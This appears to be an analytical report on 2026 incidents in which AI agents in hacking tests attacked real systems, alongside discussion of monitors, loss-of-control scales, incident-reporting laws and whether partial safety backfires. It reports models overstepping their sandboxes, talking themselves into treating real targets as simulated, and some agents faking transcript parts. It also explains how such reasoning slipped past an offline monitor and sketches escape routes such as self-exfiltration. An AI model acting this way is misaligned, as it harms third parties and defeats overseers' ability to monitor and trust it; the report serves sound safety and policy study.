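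### The monitor that accepted the model's reasoning

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents it found. Two of the monitors work while the model is running: classifiers that block requests for hacking, and auto mode, which checks each action of a coding agent before it takes effect. An *offline* monitor reads transcripts afterwards, so it can detect an attack but not prevent it.

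| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Research model | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode | Would have denied 55% of actions | 7% | 66% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident | Flagged about 1% of actions |

The classifiers' perfect score has little practical value here. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, and would have ended the legitimate test along with the attack. Anthropic has since built a live monitor for escape attempts that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents, which is encouraging, but Anthropic built it with this kind of failure in mind.

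The offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack. The monitor is based on an AI model, Opus 4.8, and reads both the reasoning and the actions of the model it checks. Mythos 5's reasoning described the internet as simulated, and the monitor accepted this and classed the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of actions instead of 1 per cent.

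This is a common-cause failure, because the argument that led Mythos 5 to set aside its own objections also got it past the monitor. A monitor is meant to catch misbehaviour when a model's own good conduct fails, but it adds less protection if both can fail because of the same argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs and a monitor normally misses 10 per cent of misbehaviour. If the two failed independently, 1 per cent of runs would contain unnoticed misbehaviour. If half of the misbehaving runs include a justification that the monitor always accepts, the figure is 5.5 per cent.

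Mythos 5 did not have to intend any of this. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal evidence, and no sign that it was explicitly aware that its reasoning was dishonest. A model that talks itself into a convenient conclusion may therefore be as hard to monitor as one that tries to deceive.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 may also tend to accept the same invalid arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models whether the software maintainer in the British incident was real, and listed the invalid reasons the models gave for thinking he or she was not. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Opus 4.8 gave invalid reasons less often than Mythos 5, but often favoured the same ones.

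If the reasoning had been hidden from every monitor, the research model's attack would probably have been missed. The offline monitor caught it only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm it had done. Running one monitor with the reasoning and one without it, and investigating if either raises an alarm, should have caught all three cases, but it would also produce more false alarms for people to check.

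### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably with good reason, that everything they could reach was part of a simulation.

The evidence for that belief was mostly what the models had written. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands one at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1 per cent that way. The model could evidently interpret the results correctly, but it rarely did so during the task.

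By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both a security failure and two problems with the models' alignment. In its full assessment in September, it called the alignment problems *biased reasoning*, meaning interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and *recklessness*, meaning a willingness to keep trying even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its first investigators had relied on the same text as the offline monitor and made much the same mistake.

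The revised account is better supported, at least for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the British incident. They found that all the invalid reasons they recorded supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, as expected if the wish to finish the task had shaped the reasoning. Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs of unstated doubt, but considers the results inconclusive. Opus 4.7 differed from Mythos 5 in that it never needed to believe that its target was simulated.

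METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks initially, and the two sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review relied solely on the risk report.

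### Secure infrastructure as one layer

In its September assessment, Anthropic writes that secure infrastructure "will always be only one of several necessary layers of defense", and that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail. It also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Both statements can be true, but they suggest different priorities.

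Suppose that 2 per cent of test environments are online by mistake, and that each of those sets an impossible task. If Mythos 5 did severe harm in 80 per cent of such cases, roughly its rate in the replication, the risk would be 1.6 per cent per test. A newer model with a rate of 30 per cent would reduce the risk to 0.6 per cent. Keeping Mythos 5 but first checking every environment, and finding nine in ten of the mistakes, would reduce it to 0.16 per cent. Using the newer model and checking the environments would reduce it to 0.06 per cent.

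On these figures, the check is the better measure to add first, and it is probably also much easier than retraining a model. Anthropic now requires this check before every hacking test. It also requires confirmation that the task is solvable and a live monitor that can end the run. In August, Anthropic admitted that it had relied mostly on one layer of protection, a correctly configured test environment, and should have had more.

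Checking that a model will behave well is also harder than checking whether it is connected to a network. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was real. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released the other version, which its employees found much more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. It now regards leaving those tasks out as a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

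The strongest support for Anthropic's position is that its boundary was missing for months without anyone noticing. A company that relies only on isolation has no other protection when that happens. But good conduct by models cannot replace isolation either, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. As in Yudkowsky's advice to designers, the people responsible for isolation and the people responsible for model conduct should each work as if the other layer will fail.

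The calculation above overstates the protection because it treats the network and the model's conduct as independent. The open connection made the instructions false, and a model told that it had no internet access had a reason to dismiss the real internet as a simulation. The same configuration error therefore removed the boundary and made good conduct less likely. The British test shows that Mythos 5 could misbehave without this error, but a check that found the open connection would have protected both layers.

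## Scales for loss of control, and laws that set a threshold

People with the same facts about the 2026 incidents disagreed about whether the developers had lost control of their AI agents. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers saw the attack on Hugging Face as the first real-world case of loss of control. The news article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* argues that nothing about the attack was completely uncontrollable, because people had chosen the training, the test and the safeguards.

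Published definitions of loss of control differ on how severe it must be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report covers only cases where people have no clear path to regaining control. A model that cheats on a test could meet the EU's definition but fall far short of the report's. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare these definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* and propose treating loss of control as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question.

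### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues use two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has started. They compare this to halting a row of falling dominoes partway, which doesn't stand the fallen ones back up. Recovery requires both stopping the harm and repairing it, and persistence measures only how hard the harm is to stop. If staff cut off a leak of private messages within a minute, its persistence is low, but nobody can make the messages private again.

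The taxonomy has three degrees:

- *Deviation*: the event causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control*: the event causes great damage, and people can contain it, though perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control*: the damage is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction.

To see which degrees of loss of control researchers have in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios. Only 12 described an outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. Of these, eight were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation.

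They converted each price into a score from 0 ($1) to 100 ($550 trillion). The scale is logarithmic, so each point multiplies the price by about 1.4. Bounded loss of control begins at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. That amount is the US government's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

### Recovery that is costly or impossible

The 2026 International AI Safety Report counts an event as loss of control only if regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) first separates events where recovery is extremely costly, which need a response plan, from those where it is impossible and only work done beforehand is useful.

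Gruetzemacher then grades incidents by the response they justify:

- *Class 0*: targeted measures, up to shutting down a single data centre.
- *Class 1*: significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as disconnecting networks or whole cloud regions.
- *Class 2*: an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, which could itself harm billions of people.

The table places three scenarios from Stix and colleagues (mild, serious and extreme) on both scales. The cost of the mild scenario is an assumption. The last column applies Gruetzemacher's definitions to scenarios that Gruetzemacher did not classify.

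| Scenario | Stix and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions, at a cost of $1 million | Deviation, 41 points | Too easy to stop to count as loss of control |
| An AI security system locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and banks across the US | Bounded, 89 points ($13.3 trillion) | Extremely costly, Class 1 or 2 |
| An AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases and hunts down the survivors | Strict, 100 points ($543.5 trillion) | Impossible |

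The scores are less precise than they look. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of the lockout by imagining that a hurricane had hit the whole country, which gave a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. They also used the same cost to score both severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of their graph. In one of the 12 scenarios, an AI email assistant slowly makes people anxious and distrustful, at a cost of about $6.3 billion a year. It gets the same score for persistence as for severity, although the company could presumably switch the assistant off in a day once someone noticed the problem.

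The absence of Deviations is also weak evidence about what "loss of control" means. Stix and colleagues infer from it that researchers don't use the term for small events, but people who write scenarios about advanced AI have an obvious reason to choose large events.

Gruetzemacher's classes are more useful to someone who has to act, because they compare the harm from an incident with the harm from stopping it. Gruetzemacher suggests that a measure becomes justified when the incident does roughly as much harm as the measure would. This rule only works if the harm from the incident includes what the AI might still do. Suppose that disconnecting a region's networks would do 500 units of harm, and that an AI has done 10 units so far but has a 10 per cent chance of doing another 10,000. A disconnection that reliably stopped the AI would prevent 1,000 units of harm on average, twice as much as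 it would do, so waiting for the AI to do 500 units of harm would be a mistake.

### Where grading stops

Extinction is the clearest irreversible state, but money is a poor measure of how bad it is. Stix and colleagues put its cost at $543.5 trillion, the average of two figures, the world's total wealth and an older estimate that values each life at $50,000. At the same value per life, a pandemic that killed 25 to 35 per cent of humanity would cost $120 trillion, and they class it as Bounded. By this measure, extinction is only about 4.5 times as bad as the pandemic. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will think the gap is far larger, because survivors of the pandemic could rebuild.

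People could also lose control permanently but survive. Gruetzemacher notes that if recovery is impossible, humanity might be marginalised or live in a dystopia indefinitely. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study because it is too uncertain to quantify, so their graph does not cover a world that is comfortable but permanently outside human control.

A small loss of control can grow into an irreversible one in at least two ways. The fast way begins when a capable AI escapes but still depends on a few computers that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this short period the *self-exfiltration window*. Shutting those computers down achieves much less once the AI has copies in many places. In the slow way, *slow capture*, organisations come to depend on AI over several years, and their staff forget how to work without it. Stix and colleagues call loss of control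 a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when control was lost.

A small loss of control should therefore count for more than its immediate harm. Suppose that each year people have a 60 per cent chance of correcting it, there is a 5 per cent chance that it becomes irreversible, and otherwise it continues. The chance that it eventually becomes irreversible is 5/65, or about 8 per cent. If people are slower to notice it and the yearly chance of correction falls to 15 per cent, the chance of an irreversible loss rises to 25 per cent. If the small loss does 1 unit of harm and the irreversible state does 10,000, expected harm is about 770 units in the first case and 2,500 in the second, nearly all of it from the chance that the loss becomes irreversible.

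Stopping the AI doesn't always end the danger either. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among many household devices before people contain it. A small program watches the news and restarts the AI when the emergency measures end. People would then face the same AI again, and it would have learned from its first attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to eliminate the threat before they lift the restrictions, if necessary by replacing the affected networks and computers.

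Less demanding measures can keep recovery possible for ordinary systems. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an AI assistant that manages someone's email can archive messages but not delete them. The inbox is just as tidy, and the owner can recover any message archived by mistake.

### Hardening society against a takeover

Gruetzemacher argues that security engineering can move some scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly". Designers would build systems around physical and mathematical limits that a superintelligence cannot get past, so they would not have to outsmart it. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control. Power plants could keep a physical shutdown switch that no software can override, and require two people to restart them.

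Such measures could be very valuable even if they did not make escape less likely. Suppose hardening turns a 1 per cent chance of extinction into a 1 per cent chance of the nationwide lockout in the table. Using the dollar values in Stix and colleagues, the expected loss falls from $5.4 trillion to $0.13 trillion, or by about 98 per cent. Unlike a box, hardening also protects people from AI systems that other developers never contained, and from people who deliberately misuse an AI.

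A second kind of preparation, such as stockpiling food and medicine, makes the emergency measures less harmful. In the earlier example, disconnecting the networks did 500 units of harm and the catastrophe did 10,000, so disconnection was worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe was above 5 per cent. If stockpiles halve the harm from disconnection, that threshold drops to 2.5 per cent. Leaders could then act on weaker evidence, which matters because good evidence may arrive too late. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from attempting a takeover.

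Gruetzemacher also has doubts about the plan. Engineers would need an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, and experts would have to continually revise it. It is unclear which organisation could manage the work, and many measures would achieve little unless most countries adopted them. All the examples above have limitations, and they assume that systems secure today would also resist a superintelligence.

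That is a large assumption. The Stuxnet worm, which humans wrote, reached computers with no internet connection at an Iranian nuclear plant. Power grids also take years to rebuild, and a rapid rise in AI abilities might leave too little time. A list of known routes also wouldn't cover a weapon that nobody has invented yet. Closing the known routes could still force an AI to rely on uncertain methods, such as persuading several people at once, and each failed attempt might alert someone. Gruetzemacher's argument is therefore more convincing as a way to reduce the number of irreversible scenarios than as a way to eliminate them.

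### Three legal thresholds

A law that requires companies to report incidents needs a clear threshold for which ones they must report, because it is unfair to penalise a company that could not have known its duty. The threshold is therefore all-or-nothing, even if the harm comes in degrees.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

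- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A *catastrophic risk* materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

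Booth describes the law's threshold as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The law's text is stricter on companies in one respect, because it also counts a loss of control that injures a single person, but it does not define "loss of control".

New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had it rewritten to follow California's law, with a few additions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that California, New York and Illinois now define a critical safety incident identically. New York gives companies less time to report one. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, notes that the reporting period starts once a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

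Two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and to report a different set of incidents.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Proposed |
| Harm that requires a report | One injury from loss of control or from a breach of the weights, or harm from a catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | 10 deaths or $100 million of damage from unintended conduct |
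| Reportable without harm | Deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, or pursuit of an unintended goal |
| Exception for tests | Only for deception, in tests designed to bring it out | Same as SB 53 | All red-teaming and other structured testing |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, SB 53's $1 billion threshold is 61 points, almost exactly where Bounded loss of control begins. The federal bill's $100 million threshold is 54 points, well inside Deviation. The federal bill's definition of loss of control is broader still, since it covers any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, it might include a shopping assistant that buys something when its user only asked for the lowest price.

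The bill's exception for testing instead narrows what companies must report. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a regulator could answer that the agents had left that environment. The response to an incident would be graded, since the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate action, from suspending one account to a full shutdown.

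### What a high bar hides

In August 2026, a California official told a legislative hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, as Mission Local reports. The law did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. The public knows about these incidents because the companies or their victims chose to disclose them.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need an investigation to find out whether a model's conduct was deceptive or showed increased risk, although a report is meant to start one. The hearing on 10 August was an example, because the METR and Redwood inquiry did not publish its findings until later that month. It found that agents had faked parts of their transcripts, which bears directly on whether they used deception, but OpenAI had no legal duty to allow the inquiry. Even with this evidence, lawyers could still dispute whether the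 attack showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

A high reporting threshold also distorts the record of which safeguards work. Suppose that agents get through an outer boundary 100 times, and an inner layer stops them 90 times. If companies report only the ten cases that end in serious harm, the inner layer will have failed in every case on record. A regulator who relied on that record would conclude that the layer was useless and that every breach leads to disaster. The record would appear to support the total-compromise assumption, but only because the reporting rule left out the 90 cases in which the layer worked.

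Rare reports also make it hard to measure improvement. If a country averages two reportable incidents a year, it will have one or none in about 41 per cent of years by chance alone, so a fall from two to one is weak evidence that a new safeguard works. A fall from 200 minor incidents to 100 would be very strong evidence that something had changed.

Lowering the reporting threshold would not be enough by itself. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena would also want to know how the sandbox worked, how long the developer took to notice the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

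### The case for a high bar

Supporters of SB 53 wanted a narrow law. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the bill's approach "very light-touch", in contrast to an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The state agency that receives reports under SB 53 told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The number of minor reports would be a serious problem with a lower reporting threshold. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which five leading models tried to cheat in 8 to 14 per cent of runs. A company that ran 100,000 such tests would have at least 8,000 attempts to report. If ten of them were serious and the agency could investigate only 100, chosen at random, each serious case would have about a 1 per cent chance of being investigated. Frequent minor reports could also lead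 officials to dismiss a real emergency as another false alarm.

Reporting also takes time when staff are busiest, and reports may describe weaknesses the company has not yet fixed. All three measures protect reports from public-records requests, but an agency that collects detailed accounts of security flaws is an attractive target for attackers. Companies may also be less willing to look for problems if they must report whatever they find.

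Arnold and Llerena think the law can deal with most of these drawbacks without hiding so much information. A company could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full report afterwards. It could report minor events periodically, in anonymous and aggregated form. A minimum standard for risk assessments would stop it from avoiding reports by not looking for problems. This would set several thresholds, each clear enough to enforce, with heavier duties for more serious events. The aggregated reports would have to include attempts that a safeguard stopped, or the record would still make the safeguards look useless.

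Secrecy also keeps other developers from learning about weaknesses they could repair. California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to share more with other governments, with vulnerable companies and, where it is safe, with the public.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The governor's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated". But the annual review that SB 53 requires covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

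## The argument that partial safety makes the eventual failure worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that partial safety could be worse than none. If a disaster is coming anyway, a measure that only postpones it gives AI more time to become powerful first. If they are right, people who write incident-reporting laws can be mistaken in assuming that fewer and smaller AI failures are better.

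Their main example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Without it she might break a few bones, and with it she might die, so an onlooker who knows all this should refuse. The argument about AI has the same structure:

1. *Certain failure*: an AI safety failure will happen.
2. *Getting worse*: the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
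3. *Comparison*: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. *Common decency*: nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

The comparison premise rests on two claims, that safety measures postpone the first failure and that AI keeps gaining power in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so none of the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would count. They also exempt most ordinary precautions, because they think AI safety measures help the systems become more powerful, while a lock on a front door doesn't help burglars become more dangerous.

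That last claim has some support. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that attempts to make models safer can also make them more capable, and recommends safety research that avoids this side effect. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, give the example of training on human feedback, which arguably made AI systems reliable enough to sell. A sandbox doesn't improve the model inside it, so the premise applies less directly to containment. But a company might run a more powerful model because it has a sandbox.

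The argument assumes that failure is certain and that the harm from it can be larger or smaller. Someone who thinks any failure would be a total loss has no reason to prefer an early one. The earlier sandbox example led to the opposite conclusion, that an inner layer is more valuable when a breach is certain, but that layer limited the damage without delaying the breach.

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into optimism, holism and mitigation. They think all three face serious difficulties.

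### Whether people can use the extra time

Delaying a failure can increase expected harm if the harm grows over time. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of harm, and that this grows by 20 per cent each year. If the chance of failure is 50 per cent a year, expected harm is 1.25 units. A safety measure that halves the yearly chance to 25 per cent doubles expected harm to 2.5 units. The average time without a failure rises from one year to three, but the failure still happens and is usually worse.

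Now suppose that after each year without a failure, people have a 30 per cent chance of solving the problem for good. The measure then lowers expected harm from about 0.86 units to 0.68, so partial safety helps again. Failure is also no longer certain, and the measure lowers the chance that it ever happens from 77 per cent to 53 per cent.

The general formula, for a yearly chance of failure p, yearly growth in harm g and a chance s of a permanent solution after each year survived, is:

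expected harm = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 + g)(1 − s))

Delay reduces expected harm if (1 + g)(1 − s) is less than 1, whatever the value of p. If harm grows by 20 per cent a year, delay helps when the yearly chance of finding a solution is above about 17 per cent. If harm doubled every year, that chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

| Yearly chance of a permanent solution | Expected harm, 50% yearly chance of failure | Expected harm, 25% yearly chance of failure |
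|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| 16.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Optimists believe that safety can improve faster than danger grows, which would put the world in the lower rows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. One is *bottlenecking*. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, such as a regulator or an off switch, and there is a limit to how reliable these can become. Another is the *perfection barrier*. Near-perfect safety requires a precision that causing harm does not, and each further improvement is harder to achieve, like hitting an ever smaller target with a dart.

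An optimist might answer that powerful AI could help improve safety. The reply, called *equilibrium fluctuation*, is that even if AI's power to protect and its power to harm grow together, its power to harm will sometimes get ahead by chance. The later this first happens, the greater the disaster will be.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can make AI perfectly safe for ever, but weaker reasons to think that delay is harmful, because that also depends on the harm from a failure continuing to grow. If that harm grew by 20 per cent a year without limit, and nobody could solve the problem, a measure that cut the yearly chance of failure to 10 per cent would make expected harm infinite. That result depends on rare failures centuries away, which would have to destroy far more than exists.

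Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that if there is a maximum level of damage, the argument applies only until AI can cause that much. They doubt there is a maximum, since a system able to kill everyone could also torture people indefinitely. But for someone who considers extinction the worst realistic outcome, the argument no longer applies once AI can cause it. From then on, delay adds years of life and a chance of finding a solution without making the failure worse.

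Some safety measures also slow the growth itself. A LessWrong commenter objects that the paper overlooks the main measure that people like Yudkowsky argue for, which is to stop building more powerful AI. In the formula, a complete halt sets g to zero, and any chance of a solution then makes delay worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues do mention that a ban on some AI research might follow from their argument, so their conclusion is less opposed to such measures than their title suggests.

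### Counting every failure or only the first

The argument is based on comparing first failures, but holists reply that people should care about everything that happens. Cappelen and colleagues give an example that supports the holists. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but 2,000 fewer people die overall. Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save the village.

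They doubt that AI is like this. The later disasters may not be certain, and the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Preventing small accidents could also bring the final disaster closer if AI then looks safe and attracts more money. Both effects are possible, but they depend on how people respond to accidents, and the four premises don't establish either one.

If failures in the numerical example don't interrupt AI's progress, the total expected harm over ten years is 13 units with a 50 per cent yearly chance of failure and 6.5 units with a 25 per cent chance. The safety measure makes the first failure worse on average, but it halves the total expected harm.

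Another kind of holist expects people to learn from a serious first failure and prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This doesn't follow, because a climber who falls later also falls less often. Suppose each failure returns AI to its original power, and the 20 per cent growth begins again. With a 50 per cent yearly chance of failure, failures do 1.25 units of harm and come every two years, on average. With a 25 per cent chance, they do 2.5 units and come every four years. The average harm per year is 0.625 units in both cases.

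The years between failures may also be valuable. In the original example, without a solution, the safety measure adds 1.25 units of expected harm and two years of life with AI, so it is worthwhile if each of those years brings more than 0.625 units of benefit. Cappelen and colleagues call such reasoning highly speculative, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. Their warning is fair for any estimate of AI's benefits, but estimates of how fast its dangers will grow are speculative too.

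### Measures that limit the damage

Cappelen and colleagues class containment as mitigation, along with other techniques that limit the harm of a failure. Their argument applies least to such measures. If an inner barrier halves the harm at failure without changing the timing, expected harm in the example falls from 1.25 to 0.625 units. If a measure halves both the harm at failure and the yearly chance of failure, the two effects cancel out and expected harm stays at 1.25 units.

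They concede much of this in a second climbing example. Handles fixed to the rock make a climber less likely to fall, and she can also grab them to slow down if she does. Giving her handles could be "a great idea" even though she would climb higher. Many containment measures resemble the handles. A cap on payments, for instance, limits how much an AI can steal no matter when it starts, though the company has to keep the cap in place as the AI becomes more powerful.

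Cappelen and colleagues doubt mitigation partly for the same reasons they doubt optimism. The people and devices that limit damage are fallible, and harm is harder to undo than to cause. Some harm, such as death, is permanent. These points show that mitigation will be incomplete, which someone who counts expected harm already assumes. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that these points don't show that mitigation is harmful.

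To show that, they argue that mitigation can also change when failures happen. It may delay them, or it may make very early and very late failures more likely without changing the average time to failure. The second effect raises the average harm if harm grows by a fixed percentage each year. For example, a failure certain to come after ten years would do 6.2 units of harm, while one equally likely to come after five or fifteen years would do 8.9 on average, because the late failure does much more harm than the early one. But they don't name a mitigation measure that has this effect.

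A safety measure can therefore affect when failure happens, how much harm it does and how likely a solution is, and the overall result depends on all three. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini recommends a similar overall assessment in reply to a related argument, that aligned AI is dangerous because criminals can control it more easily. He proposes comparing the chance of a safe outcome with the measure to the chance without it. Listing bad things that might happen afterwards is not enough, since many of them would happen anyway.

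### People who feel safer may take more risks

A safety measure can work as designed and still fail to reduce harm if it changes how people behave. A company that trusts its sandbox may run more agents or give them access to more systems. The argument from this effect, called *risk compensation*, doesn't assume that failure is certain or that harm grows, so it is separate from the climb to Armageddon argument.

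Other safety fields provide some evidence. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) summarises a 1975 study by Peltzman, which linked seatbelt rules to more aggressive driving that offset at least part of the protection. It also summarises later research that associated compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey with rougher play. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and proposed *risk homeostasis*, the theory that people keep their risk at a target level and cancel out any gain in safety by taking more risks.

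According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a review by Hedlund in 2000 found risk compensation in some settings but not in others. Hedlund identified four factors that matter: whether people can see the safety measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. A designer therefore can't take an estimate of how much risk compensation reduces the benefit of seatbelts and apply it to a sandbox.

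Hedlund's list suggests that AI companies may take more risks when they have safeguards. Their managers know which safeguards they have, often believe in them, make money from wider use and decide how much access to give. The 2026 incidents fit this pattern, since OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have been more careful about switching off other safeguards for their hacking tests if they had known that the models could reach the internet.

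Two modest changes in behaviour can outweigh a good safeguard. If a safeguard halves the chance of failure in each deployment and the company responds with 50 per cent more deployments, the expected number of failures falls by a quarter instead of half. If the company also gives the AI extra access that makes each failure 50 per cent worse, expected harm is 12.5 per cent higher than it was before the safeguard.

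Whether a partial safeguard makes the eventual failure worse depends largely on whether people judge the safeguard correctly. Suppose a company behaves as Wilde's theory predicts and always accepts the same perceived risk. If it knows that a safeguard halves the risk, it doubles its use of AI. The total risk is unchanged, but the company gets twice as much useful work. If it wrongly believes that the same safeguard removes 90 per cent of the risk, it uses AI ten times as much, and the true risk rises fivefold. Honest testing of safeguards would therefore prevent much of the harm, as would permissions that staff can't widen whenever they feel safe.

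There is little evidence from AI itself, and most of it consists of warnings. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the point about seatbelts to AI by analogy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case for AI agents and lists as an open objection that continued use may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. It rates this objection as high and adds that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve it. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI risk for many years, worried in a 2025 interview that successful alignment research could give people a false sense of security (quoted in *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*). None of these sources measures the size of the effect.

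Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while it has safety problems they can see and understand. Solving those problems might therefore bring the release forward and leave less time for problems that leaders don't notice. If competition would make them release the AI anyway, however, solving the visible problems removes some of the danger without bringing the release forward.

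*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) mathematically models a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it. In this model, weak rules can backfire, but suitable standards for both companies lead to better safety and performance than no rules. The result depends on assumptions about how the companies bargain, so it shows that backfire is possible but not how common it is.

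### Small failures as warnings

Small failures that people notice can instead make them more careful. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases, and OpenAI responded more strongly to its next escape. These incidents don't count as failures under Cappelen and colleagues' definition, so people learned from them before the first failure. Learning from such incidents is one way to use the time that partial safety provides.

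A warning helps only if people act on it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes deliberately creating an early warning by giving an AI a goal that leads it to break out of an inner box and press a button as soon as it can, while an outer box still contains it. It sketches a theorem that, under several assumptions, people would never build a dangerous AI. One assumption is that they immediately stop making stronger systems when an AI presses the button. The value of catching an AI in an escape attempt depends on the same response.

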